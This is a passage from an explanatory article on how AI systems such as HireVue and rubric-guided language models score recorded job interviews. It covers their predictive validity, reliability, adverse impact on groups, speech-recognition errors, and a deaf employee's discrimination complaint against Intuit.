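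The overall result compares a candidate with the other people who took the assessment for that position, so it depends on who those people were. Suppose a make-up artist's answers beat those of 70% of outside applicants but only 25% of her experienced colleagues. If the score is a percentile, the same answers put her in the top tier with a score of 70 when the software compares her with applicants, and in the bottom tier with a score of 25 when it compares her with colleagues.

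Ranking staff by percentile within a redundancy pool also always puts about a third of them in the bottom tier, even if they all interviewed well. An employer can reasonably use such a ranking to compare people, but would be wrong to tell an employee that a bottom-tier result shows she lacks a skill.

### Language models with a marking scheme

A large language model can score an interview without HireVue's thousands of rated answers. The vendor gives it the question, the transcript and a rubric that describes each level of each competency, then asks it to choose a level.

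*Beyond the Resumé* (2026) tested this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5. The rubric is a grid with a row for each quality and a column for each level, and the model revises its estimate as the interview goes on. In one example, an applicant claimed on their CV that a fraud-detection system had gone into use, but explained in the interview that it had not. The model moved its estimate slightly from high towards medium, with the explanation that the company had held the system back for reasons that did not reflect on the applicant. A candidate can read and dispute an explanation like this, which they could not do with a list of 768 numbers.

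These models can match human markers fairly well. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a language model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. The experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) also found software about as reliable as human experts at scoring interviews for competitive selection. As in HireVue's study, the human raters watched videos and the software had only text.

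An older result was much worse. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rate the recorded answers in their public collection. The rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.42, so the model tended to give lower ratings to the answers that people rated higher. On interviews with 101 hotel employees, the correlation was +0.33. But Wang and colleagues asked only for numbers and gave the model no rubric, and much better models have come out since. The result is a reason to test a model on the actual task before using it, but it is weak evidence about how a current model with a good rubric would perform.

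Small changes to the instructions can also affect the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed the score labels, the reference answers and the order of the levels in the rubric, and found that the scores shifted, more for some models than for others. So a vendor that rewrites the instructions has changed the scoring method, even if it keeps the same model.

Language models, like the regression models, may reward general fluency. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to 12 questions about four competencies and to one neutral question. The language model's scores were closely related across the competencies and were also related to the scores for the neutral question. Apparently, people who wrote well scored well on everything. Neither a rubric nor human raters can turn a score into a prediction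 of job performance.

Vendors now use different scoring methods. VidCruiter (2026), a competitor of HireVue, launched rubric-based AI scoring of pre-recorded interviews in May 2026. HireVue still scores interviews with RoBERTa and a penalised regression. It uses a separate language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to summarise interviews and to write explanations of the scores if the employer turns that feature on. These explanations draw on behaviours from the same rating scale, so they may well be sensible feedback, but they do not show how the regression reached its result.

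### What to ask the vendor for

The employer should have the selection records, but the vendor is usually the only one who can say how the software worked on the day. An investigator should ask for:

- The exact version of the model and the date it came into use. The vendor should also say what inputs it took (words, voice or face), what outcome it learned to predict, and who the people in the training data were.
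- The transcript that the software scored, to compare with the recording. HireVue's 2022 example gives an interview with insufficient data a code of −2 and tells the employer to offer a retake. A failed recording should therefore not produce a low score, but a long and garbled transcript might.
- The questions as the candidate saw them, with the competency each one was meant to measure. The vendor should say whether the model had learned from answers to the same questions.
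- The comparison group. This means who was in it, how many people there were, and how the vendor converted the predicted rating into the reported score.
- The cut score or tier boundaries, and who set them and when. HireVue says that employers set these, so the vendor may only be able to supply the settings it has on file.
- For a language model, the full instructions, the rubric and the model's original output, as well as any change a person made afterwards. *OASIS* (2026) describes an assessment system that keeps this trail from the version of the rubric to the final score, so it is a realistic thing to ask for.

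The vendor can also rescore the interview by running the same version of its system on a corrected transcript, which shows whether transcription errors affected the score. HireVue already measures how scores change when it removes individual sentences. All of these checks require the original data. HireVue recommends keeping it for two years but lets the employer choose the period, so the first request should be to preserve the recording and the transcript.

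## Testing whether the score predicts good work

To find out whether people with high interview scores also do good work, researchers collect scores for a group of workers, measure how well the same people do the job, and calculate how closely the two go together. The result is the score's criterion validity. (The criterion is whatever measure of performance the researchers chose, such as sales or a supervisor's rating.)

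Liff and colleagues tested whether scores from the models in HireVue's 2024 study predicted performance, and found an average correlation of 0.24 across five American employers. An employer sorting thousands of applications could make good use of that, but the correlation is low enough that the score will often be wrong about an individual.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means

A correlation is calculated by converting each person's score and performance into standard deviations above or below the average, multiplying the two numbers for each person, and averaging the products. People who are above average on both, or below average on both, raise the correlation, while someone who interviews badly but works well lowers it. With a correlation of 0.24, the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance (0.24 squared).

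It is easier to picture this by counting people. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that someone in the bottom half by score performs in the top half is

½ − arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For 0.24 this gives 0.5 − 0.077, or 0.423. So about 42 of every 100 people in the bottom half by score would perform in the top half. If the score had nothing to do with the job, it would be 50.

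| Correlation | Of 100 people in the bottom half on one measure, number in the top half on the other |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.24 | 42 |
| 0.32 | 40 |
| 0.47 | 34 |
| 0.72 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 |

The formula also applies to a choice between two colleagues. If the correlation between score and performance is 0.24, the colleague with the higher score is the better performer about 58 times in 100.

An employer can still gain a lot from such a score. If it hired the top 10% of applicants by score, they would on average perform 0.42 standard deviations above the average applicant, or better than about two-thirds of all applicants. The employer would wrongly reject many good people, but it would have better staff than if it had picked applicants at random.

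In a redundancy, the employer gains much less from the same correlation, and the people it misjudges lose more. If an employer with a large workforce dismisses the lowest-scoring sixth of its staff, the average performance of those who remain rises by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Even a perfect measure would raise it by only 0.3, because most people keep their jobs either way.

### The five employers behind the figure

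| Workers | Measure of performance | Number of people | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Revenue compared with marketing spending | 228 | 0.27 |
| Sporting goods retailer's call centre | Quality assurance score | 165 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare company's call centre | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance workers at a manufacturer | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
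| Insurance customer service, call centre | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The results are consistent, which is in HireVue's favour. Allowing only for chance, the average across all 1,124 people is between about 0.18 and 0.29. But four of the five groups worked in call centres, where talking clearly is most of the job, and none sold anything face to face. The results are therefore weaker evidence for make-up artists, who also need to be skilled at applying make-up.

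In four of the studies, applicants took the interview and the employer measured their performance after hiring them. Only the healthcare company's study tested people already doing the job. Liff and colleagues compared their interview scores with what customers said about them.

The true figure for applicants may be higher than 0.24. If employers rejected people with low scores, the ones who would have done worst never started work, and their absence weakens the correlation. The supervisors' ratings were also crude. After a worker had been in the job for about three months, the supervisor answered a single question by choosing one of three answers. Liff and colleagues did not correct for either problem because they knew too little about how each employer had used the scores.

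Vendors may also quote 0.66 from the same study, which measures only how closely the software agreed with the human raters. Agreement ranged from 0.55 for teamwork to 0.74 for compassion. The human ratings were only moderately reliable, with a reliability that was coincidentally also 0.66, where 1 means no measurement error. Even perfect software could therefore not have scored much above 0.81, the square root of that reliability.

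### Taking the interview twice

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If a score changes a lot from one week to the next, it cannot be a good measure of a lasting quality such as dependability.

HireVue could compare scores from the same person because many people apply for several jobs or try again after a rejection. Across about 180,000 pairs of scores, the average correlation was 0.72. By the formula above, if an employer set the cutoff at the median, about 24 of every 100 people would switch between passing and failing if they retook the interview.

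The calculation also works for the lowest band, where Lizzie's score put her. Suppose the band holds the bottom third of candidates. At 0.72, about a third of the people in it would move to a higher band if they sat the interview again, even if their ability hadn't changed. They might get a question that suits them better, or remember a better example.

Scores were steadier for some competencies than for others. Communication had a correlation of 0.82, partly because the software scored it on every answer. Safety and compliance had a correlation of only 0.51, at which 33 of every 100 people would fall on the other side of the cutoff in a repeat interview. An overall score that combines several competencies should be steadier than most of its parts, so its correlation may be higher than 0.72. But for most competencies, half of the repeat interviews came within two weeks, and a longer gap would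 probably lower the correlation.

If practice raises everyone's score by five points, the correlation stays the same, but someone who has done many recorded interviews still has an advantage over a colleague doing her first.

### What the Landers audit found

Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist and consultant, finished an audit of HireVue's assessments in October 2020, and the company published the executive summary (HireVue, 2020). Landers compared HireVue's video interviews, games and methods of analysing jobs with professional and American government standards. He looked at their use in hiring and promotion, but not in redundancy.

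Landers spent 18 hours in meetings and reading documents from a 983-page collection. He also took the video interview as an applicant would. HireVue saw a draft and suggested factual corrections. The statistics in the audit are HireVue's own, and Landers warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he had received.

He found that HireVue generally followed best practice and met or exceeded industry standards for high-stakes assessments, and that no weakness critically undermined its approach. He was most impressed by how it worked out what a job requires. HireVue would survey or interview 10 to 15 high-performing employees and as many managers, then use focus groups to settle disagreements. An employer that used HireVue in a redundancy should be able to say whether anyone did this for the posts that remained.

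Landers also listed weaknesses. Agreement among the human raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, which was lower than he would have liked. Earlier research typically reported 0.84, though he thought the two might not be on the same scale. HireVue had some evidence that a model trained on one set of questions worked on others about the same competency, but he wanted more. HireVue had not kept its validation studies together, and it described their performance measures too briefly for him to judge them. Some of the validity figures for the games seemed to come from the same people HireVue had used to develop the scoring, which tends to inflate such figures.

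It is also unclear whether the audit's findings apply to the MAC interviews. HireVue said it would not score new questions from an employer in a standard interview, and Landers left technical skills and job knowledge out of his review. MAC's question about how to create a smoky eye surely tests job knowledge. Perhaps the software did not score the answer, or perhaps MAC had a custom assessment, in which case the audit's praise for the standard interview does not apply to it.

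### Why HireVue once reported 0.47

HireVue had told Landers of a much better result, an average correlation of 0.47 across 20 studies and 83,569 people. Individual studies ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. At the average correlation, 34 of every 100 people who scored in the bottom half would perform in the top half, instead of 42.

The two averages most likely differ because they describe different products. HireVue's older custom models were trained to predict a particular employer's outcome, whereas the models in the 2024 study were trained on human ratings and had to work for any employer. A model trained directly on an outcome should predict it better, at least at the company that supplied the data.

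The outcomes may also have differed. HireVue gave them only labels such as "job performance" or "turnover". The later studies averaged 225 people each, but the earlier ones averaged more than 4,000, and an employer is more likely to have records of who left than careful performance ratings for that many staff. If any of the custom models predicted who got hired, as HireVue's model for flight attendants did, a high correlation would show only that the software agreed with the recruiters. And if HireVue tested any of the models on the same people it had trained them on, the correlation would be too high.

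Facial analysis probably explains little of the gap, since facial and voice analysis together added almost nothing in the one model with published figures. For a recent score from a standard HireVue interview, 0.24 is the better estimate. A vendor that relies on 0.47 for a custom model should provide the study of that model.

### Sales at a cosmetics retailer

One study in the audit covers work similar to the make-up artists'. It compared sales in a cosmetics retail role in 2017 and 2019, before and after the employer introduced HireVue's product. The numbers were 470 for 2017 and 1,084 for 2019. The average value of a sale rose by 0.18 standard deviations and the average number of units sold by 0.24.

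These improvements are modest, though a large retailer would be pleased with them. If sales follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.18 means an average result in 2019 would have been higher than about 57% of the results in 2017.

But the study did not control for outside causes, as Landers pointed out. The economy was growing over those two years. The retailer may also have raised prices, launched popular products or trained its staff better, and any of these could increase sales without better hiring. A comparison with similar shops that had not yet adopted the product would have removed much of the doubt.

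The audit does not name the employer, so we can't assume it was MAC or another Estée Lauder brand. Even if better hiring caused the whole rise, the study would be evidence for using the interview to choose new sales staff, but not for using it to decide which experienced staff to dismiss.

### Independent tests

Early tests by journalists showed that some rival tools could fail badly. In 2021 Hilke Schellmann, who later reported Lizzie's story, tried two of them for MIT Technology Review and answered the questions by reading a Wikipedia article aloud in German. Curious Thing's software gave her 6 out of 9 for English. MyInterview's software transcribed the German as English nonsense and rated her a 73% match for the job. The same year, the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found that wearing glasses or having a bookshelf in the background changed the personality results from Retorio,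 another vendor. These tests are now dated, because a bookshelf can't affect software that scores only a transcript, and a decent system should detect when someone is speaking the wrong language.

Academic researchers have looked more systematically, mostly at systems they built themselves. Hickman and colleagues had 99 people take their mock interviews twice, about two weeks apart. The models trained on interviewers' judgements had an average test-retest correlation of 0.50, so a third of people would have switched between the top and bottom halves of the ranking. The correlation was 0.70 for extraversion but only 0.23 for emotional stability. For one of the three emotional stability models it was 0.09, so that model would have been about as good as chance at identifying calm employees.

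The researchers also tested whether the scores predicted students' academic results. The scores helped predict school grades and admissions test results, in some cases adding to what interviewers' ratings and the students' descriptions of themselves already predicted. They did not significantly predict university grades. Students in mock interviews differ greatly from shop workers, but this is the right kind of test for redundancy decisions because it measures what the score adds to information people already have.

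A later study, *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025), tried to measure cognitive ability. It found that only the words helped, while voice and facial behaviour added nothing. The evidence for the scores' validity was mixed. Models trained on observers' ratings of intellect were more strongly related to outcomes than the ratings themselves were. This is possible because a model can pick up what the observers broadly agree on and leave out some of their individual errors. However, the same models were poor at telling intellect apart from other qualities.

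The most impressive result for a commercial product comes from Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and an AI tool used by most Fortune 100 companies score 1,019 interviews. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting which applicants had a job a year later and how senior it was.

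The recruiters' marks varied with the time of day and bunched together, and a candidate's first answer influenced the marks for later ones. The software had these problems to a lesser degree or not at all. This is a fair comparison of people and software on the same interviews. HireVue could not make this comparison in its 2024 study because nobody had rated the five employers' interviews by hand.

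But people can get a job without being good at it. If other employers also like fluent candidates, software that rewards fluency will predict who gets hired elsewhere, whether or not fluent people are better programmers. The study gives employers good reason to doubt their recruiters' marks, but much less reason to trust a score over an employee's actual work.

### When a language model does the marking

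HireVue's regression gives the same transcript the same score every time, but a large language model may not. Developers can set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero. Retesting is still needed, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), because tiny differences in computer arithmetic can change the output and the company behind the model may update it without notice.

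*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sample interview answers, and collected 4,600 ratings. Their consistency on repeated marking ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and only one model passed 0.75. Even consistent ratings can be wrong. The "pro" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always rated an answer on receiving tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while the "mini" version always rated it "Leaning Hire", so at least one of them was wrong every time.

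The low consistency figures look worse than they are. The statistic compares the variation in ratings of the same answer to the differences between answers. All ten answers came from a popular collection of model answers, and 77% of the ratings were "Leaning Hire", so there was little difference to detect. In 62% of the test conditions, a model gave the same rating every time. The instructions also contained no rubric, and there were no human ratings to compare with. The paper says identical answers got very different ratings depending on the question, but each question came with its own answer, so the answers may explain the gap. The study is a good reason to retest the scores whenever a vendor switches versions.

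Candidates may worry more that their wording will affect the score. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had GPT-5.4-mini write 540 interview answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. Each came in three versions meant to contain the same evidence: one standard, one chatty and one short. In 27 groups from an early round, an AI-assisted check had judged the three versions equivalent, and all three should have received the same verdict. With plain scoring, the verdicts matched in 23 groups. When the evaluator had to classify the evidence before deciding, they matched in 25. In one of the other two groups, about duplicate orders, the evaluator passed one version and rejected the other two.

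About one in seven groups of supposedly equivalent answers got mixed verdicts under plain scoring. The answers were synthetic and AI supplied most of the reference judgements, so this doesn't measure how often real candidates are harmed. Some answers within a group may also have differed in ways that mattered.

Alsayed also tried withholding a verdict whenever equivalent versions got different ones. In the final test, this held back 11 decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgements. Checking for stability can therefore delay good decisions along with bad ones. The study's more useful idea is to treat an answer that lacks evidence of a skill differently from one that shows bad practice. A short answer about handling complaints does not show that the person handles them badly, but a single low score can hide that difference.

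### How human interviewers compare

The alternative to software is usually a person, and people are often poor interviewers. In an unstructured interview, the manager asks whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. According to *Objective and bias-free measures of candidate motivation during job applications*, professionals hardly agree with each other in such interviews and are swayed by things unrelated to the job.

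A structured interview, with fixed questions and a marking scheme, does better. Liff and colleagues compare their 0.24 with an average of 0.32 for structured interviews marked by people. The 0.32 comes from a 2022 review by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues, which drew on 105 results, compared with HireVue's five.

Errors in performance measures lower every correlation. After correcting for them, Sackett's review put structured interviews at 0.42 and unstructured ones at 0.19. If the performance measures in HireVue's five studies had a reliability of 0.6, a common assumption for supervisors' ratings, the same correction would raise 0.24 to about 0.31, between the two kinds of interview. The comparison is rough because the jobs and measures differed, but it suggests that HireVue's product predicts performance better than the unstructured interviews many managers would otherwise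 conduct.

Software also scores interviews more consistently than people do. Liff and colleagues cite research in which human scores from interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.30. Their own correlation of 0.72 for software scores came from interviews much closer together, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but software does remove the error caused by an interviewer's mood and habits.

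If a person needs 30 minutes to rate an interview, rating 25,000 applicants would take 12,500 hours. Few employers would pay for that, so without automation most of those applicants would realistically get a quick look at their CV, or no look at all. This is a strong argument for automation in mass recruitment, but a weak one when a manager has to choose among a dozen staff, because proper structured interviews with all of them take a day or two.

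### When AI asks the questions and people decide

Supporters of AI interviews often cite *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The experiment randomly assigned applicants to a spoken interview with an AI agent, a spoken interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two.

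Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reprints the study's abstract, reports that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Because the researchers assigned applicants at random, these differences are much more convincing than the before-and-after comparison at the cosmetics retailer.

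In every group, though, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says the study "evaluates machine screening", which is misleading because the AI asked the questions and collected the answers, but the experiment did not test whether software can score them. The AI also held a conversation, so the results may not carry over to recorded interviews.

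With AI interviews, starts rose by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, so a new employee was about as likely to stay for a month whether an AI or a person had done the interview. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* likewise reports that retention rose in proportion to offers, with no significant difference in dismissals. The AI interviews helped recruiters find a larger number of suitable people, and the extra hires seem to have been as good as the rest. That is valuable to a company that struggles to fill posts, but it does not show that the average hire was better.

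eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI.

### Staff who already have a record

Nearly all of this evidence concerns applicants, about whom the employer knows little. For existing staff, the employer needs to know whether the score adds anything to the performance records it already has. Psychologists call this incremental validity, and it depends on how much the score and the records overlap.

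Suppose past appraisals have a correlation of 0.5 with future performance, the interview score has one of 0.24, and the two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The best combination of them accounts for this share of the variation in performance:

R² = (0.5² + 0.24² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.27

The appraisals alone explain 25% of the variance in job performance, which is a correlation of 0.50. Adding the interview raises the correlation to 0.52. The gain shrinks if the interview and the appraisals are more strongly correlated with each other, and it disappears if that correlation reaches 0.48. The interview would still have a correlation of 0.24 with job performance, but it would add nothing to what the appraisals already predict.

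In this example, the best combination also gives the interview an effective weight of only about 13%. Its effective weight was 88% in the earlier example, where managers' ratings were bunched together.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and real appraisals may be much worse. If a manager has favourites, this year's appraisals will predict next year's very well, because the same people will be rated highly in both. A better test uses something the manager does not control, such as sales adjusted for the branch. If an employer prefers the interview because its records are poor or the jobs are changing, it needs to show that they are.

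HireVue's study of 259 call-centre staff is the closest published evidence, and it shows that the score can be related to performance among people already in the job. But the performance measure was a customer survey, and an employer that has survey results for its staff can use them directly instead of predicting them from a video interview. The staff in that study were also helping with research, whereas the make-up artists knew their jobs were at stake.

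A large employer could run the missing test. It would interview staff when no jobs were at risk, keep the scores from their managers, and check a year later whether the scores improved a forecast based on earlier appraisals and sales. It would need nearly 300 people to have a good chance of detecting a gain as small as the one in the example. A single shop has too few staff for this and would have to rely on someone else's study, but Liff and colleagues did not test what the score added to past appraisals.

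## Testing for unequal results

A score can predict job performance and still reject one group far more often than another. Psychologists call a measured gap in pass rates adverse impact. They usually express it as an impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 50 men and 50 women applying for ten jobs. If three men and seven women get the jobs, the pass rates are 6% and 14%, and the impact ratio is 0.43.

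American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. It comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, under which a smaller gap can still count against an employer if many people were assessed, and a larger gap may not if few were. A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the assessment may measure something the job requires. British law has no such threshold.

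### Why the cut score matters

The impact ratio changes with the cut score. To compare groups without choosing one, researchers use the standardized group difference, Cohen's d:

d = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

If men average 52.8 points and women average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 0.14, which is a small gap. A woman picked at random would outscore a man picked at random about 46 times in 100.

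Whether a gap of 0.14 breaks the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Share of the higher-scoring group that passes | Share of the lower-scoring group that passes | Impact ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 87% | 0.97 |
| 66% | 61% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.78 |
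| 5% | 3.7% | 0.74 |

If scores follow a bell curve, for example, a cut score set 1.28 standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average passes 10% of that group. The same cut score is 1.42 standard deviations above the lower-scoring group's average, so only 7.8% of that group passes.

The ratio of the two groups' pass rates drops below 0.8 once the employer passes fewer than about 15% of the higher-scoring group. So a vendor can truthfully report that its software passed the four-fifths test at a lenient cut score, while an employer using the same software can fail it at a strict one.

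In a redundancy, most people usually keep their jobs, which makes the ratio of retention rates look reassuring. In the first row of the table, the employer keeps 90% of the higher-scoring group and 87% of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.97. But it dismisses 10% of the first group and nearly 13% of the second, so people in the lower-scoring group are about 27% more likely to lose their jobs. Anyone checking a redundancy should compare dismissal rates too.

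### HireVue's published figures

Liff and colleagues compared women's scores with men's, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants' scores with white applicants', and the scores of people aged 40 or over with those of younger people. Across the 15 models, the differences ranged from −0.14 to 0.06, where a negative number means that the first group in the comparison scored lower. The average was −0.01, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The gaps were similar to or smaller than those in the human raters' marks. An employer can fairly cite this if the alternative is a manager with no training in interviewing.

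These figures come from the same interviews HireVue used to train the models, and the training penalized group differences, so small gaps are expected. Data from four of the five employers in the study provide a harder test. Differences in the average interview score at those employers ranged from −0.20 to 0.10, and 12 of the 14 comparisons were statistically compatible with no difference. Some of the wider range is probably due to chance. But if a gap of 0.20 is real, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 when the employer passes fewer than about 36% of the higher-scoring group, and it is 0.69 when the employer passes 10% of that group.

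Small gaps can also add up when an employer combines several competencies. Suppose one group scores 0.10 lower on each of five competencies, and the competencies have a correlation of 0.58 with each other, which was the average in the study. The gap in the combined score is then

5 × 0.10 / √(5 + 20 × 0.58) = 0.12

The audit by Richard Landers that HireVue published in 2020 also covered pass rates. HireVue had calculated them with the cut score at the 34th percentile, so about 66% of people passed, and Landers found no significant adverse impact. That cut score is roughly the top of HireVue's lowest band, so the check is useful to an employer that rejects only that band but much less useful to one that interviews the top 10%. Landers recommended a separate study of each customer's applicants.

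Another problem with the figures from the training interviews is that they rely on the software described earlier, which guessed each applicant's sex, race and age from video thumbnails. In an earlier study, it put 9% of people in the wrong age group. Such mistakes mix the groups together and usually make the gap between them look smaller. Suppose that one applicant in five is 40 or over, and that the software puts 9% of each age group in the wrong one. Only about 72% of the people it labels as 40 or over are actually that old. If the true gap is 0.20 and the mistakes are unrelated to how people interview, the measured gap will be 0.14.

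Age matters a lot in redundancies because long-serving staff tend to be older. Yet Liff and colleagues report only sex and race for the employers' samples, so their age results depend entirely on software's guesses from thumbnails. The software had no category for Native Americans or people of mixed race.

The reported results do not cover disabled people. According to the audit, HireVue makes accommodations on request and recommends another form of assessment if it cannot make the interview equitable. It therefore avoids claiming that its scores are valid for disabled candidates. An average for all disabled people would mean little, because a wheelchair user and someone with a stammer face different problems in a recorded interview.

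### Do faces and voices widen the gap?

Booth and colleagues tested for unequal results using mock interviews with 733 people, mostly students. Trained raters rated how hireable each person seemed. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women so that the two groups had nearly identical average ratings, and trained models to predict the ratings from words, voice, or face and body movement. If the 10% of people with the highest human ratings had passed, men and women would have passed at the same rate.

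| What the model used | Rank correlation with human ratings | Impact ratio if the top 10% pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| All combined | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Adding the voice and face to the words barely improved the predictions, but it pushed the impact ratio below four-fifths.

Only about 52 of the 524 people passed each time, and the researchers always divided the lower pass rate by the higher, so chance alone would usually put the ratio below 1. Picking 52 people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82. The 0.87 for words is therefore no sign of bias, and chance could easily produce the 0.76 for the combined model. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 0.52 for faces, since only about 3% of random draws would be so uneven. The face model's ratio also fell below 0.8 in 99 of 100 repeats with different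 splits of the data, but these repeats used the same people.

The face model was also less accurate for men than for women, with a difference of 0.15 between the two correlations. Equal pass rates would not reveal a problem like that, because a model whose scores are close to random for one group can still pass the same share of that group as of the other while selecting the wrong people.

Removing the features that best revealed a person's gender raised the combined model's ratio to 0.87, but its correlation with the ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38. This step removed all the facial features but kept most of the features based on words, although words also reveal gender to some extent. Liff and colleagues cite the study as one of their reasons for scoring only text.

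### When the software mishears someone

Text-only scoring does not use the face, but it depends on speech recognition. Researchers measure speech recognition mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes the best-known comparison, published in 2020. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech-recognition systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the systems had trouble with pronunciation, not just vocabulary. Later tests found that OpenAI's widely used Whisper model was more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, which matters for British employers that buy American software.

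*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives more recent error rates for four groups of speakers in the U.S. Pacific Northwest, including the Yakama, a Native American people.

| System | White | African American | Yakama | Mexican American |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
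| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |

Error rates depended as much on the system as on the speaker's group. Amazon's system made fewer errors with Mexican American speakers than any of the other three made with white speakers. HireVue's 2024 study used Rev AI, which is not in the table, so these figures can't be used as HireVue's own error rate.

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss the people with the worst results. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which systems did worst with women who spoke minority dialects. But an accent does not always mean more errors. In one dataset examined in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), error rates were lower than average for several groups of non-native speakers.

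Speech-recognition errors can be far worse for deaf people. Most commercial systems were trained on fluent speech by people without disabilities, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), and are less accurate when someone's rhythm or articulation differs. They may drop small words or invent whole phrases. A 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues found that several systems got, on average, about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists studies that found lower accuracy for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow.

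How much transcription errors change an interview score depends on how many there are and which words they affect. In a 250-word answer, an error rate of 15% means about 38 mistakes, and 50% means 125. In the earlier example of a two-word model, missing "resolved" would lower a candidate's score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Real models use thousands of features, so a single missed word matters much less, and some errors, such as "a" for "the", hardly matter at all. But when half the words are wrong, the model is scoring a text very different from what the person said.

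HireVue's software scored machine transcripts, so its group results already include the effect of these transcription errors. Any errors Rev AI made therefore did not produce large average gaps between the racial groups that HireVue tested. But errors could still seriously harm a few people without changing a group's average much. If the software badly misheard the accents of 5% of a group, and each of those people lost a full standard deviation, the group's average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

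### D.K. and the promotion at Intuit

D.K. is a deaf Pawnee woman who worked five tax seasons for Intuit, the American company that makes TurboTax tax software. She uses sign language and speaks English with a deaf accent. Most of what the public knows about her case comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which gives only her side.

Speech recognition software had already caused her trouble in her first year at Intuit, when it marked her down for straying from the script on customer calls. In a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software had gotten her words wrong and that she had been following the script. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of correcting the measure. She still earned a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role advising tax associates on a team of about 400.

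In 2023 D.K. told the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. Her manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager post, and she applied in spring 2024. On 21 June, Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview.

The interview had about a dozen video questions, most about managing people, such as what to do about an employee who arrives late. A recorded voice asked the questions, so D.K. requested a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue. She says she found no such option and had to use Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes, especially with complicated words. Elsewhere the complaint says that only portions of the audio lacked subtitles, and D.K. has written much the same, so it is unclear how many questions this affected.

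Intuit rejected her on 13 August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise answers, adapt how she spoke to her audience, and "practice active listening". The last suggestion was evidently made without considering that she was deaf.

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU and other groups filed her complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Intuit and HireVue both said the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade news site HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provided reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

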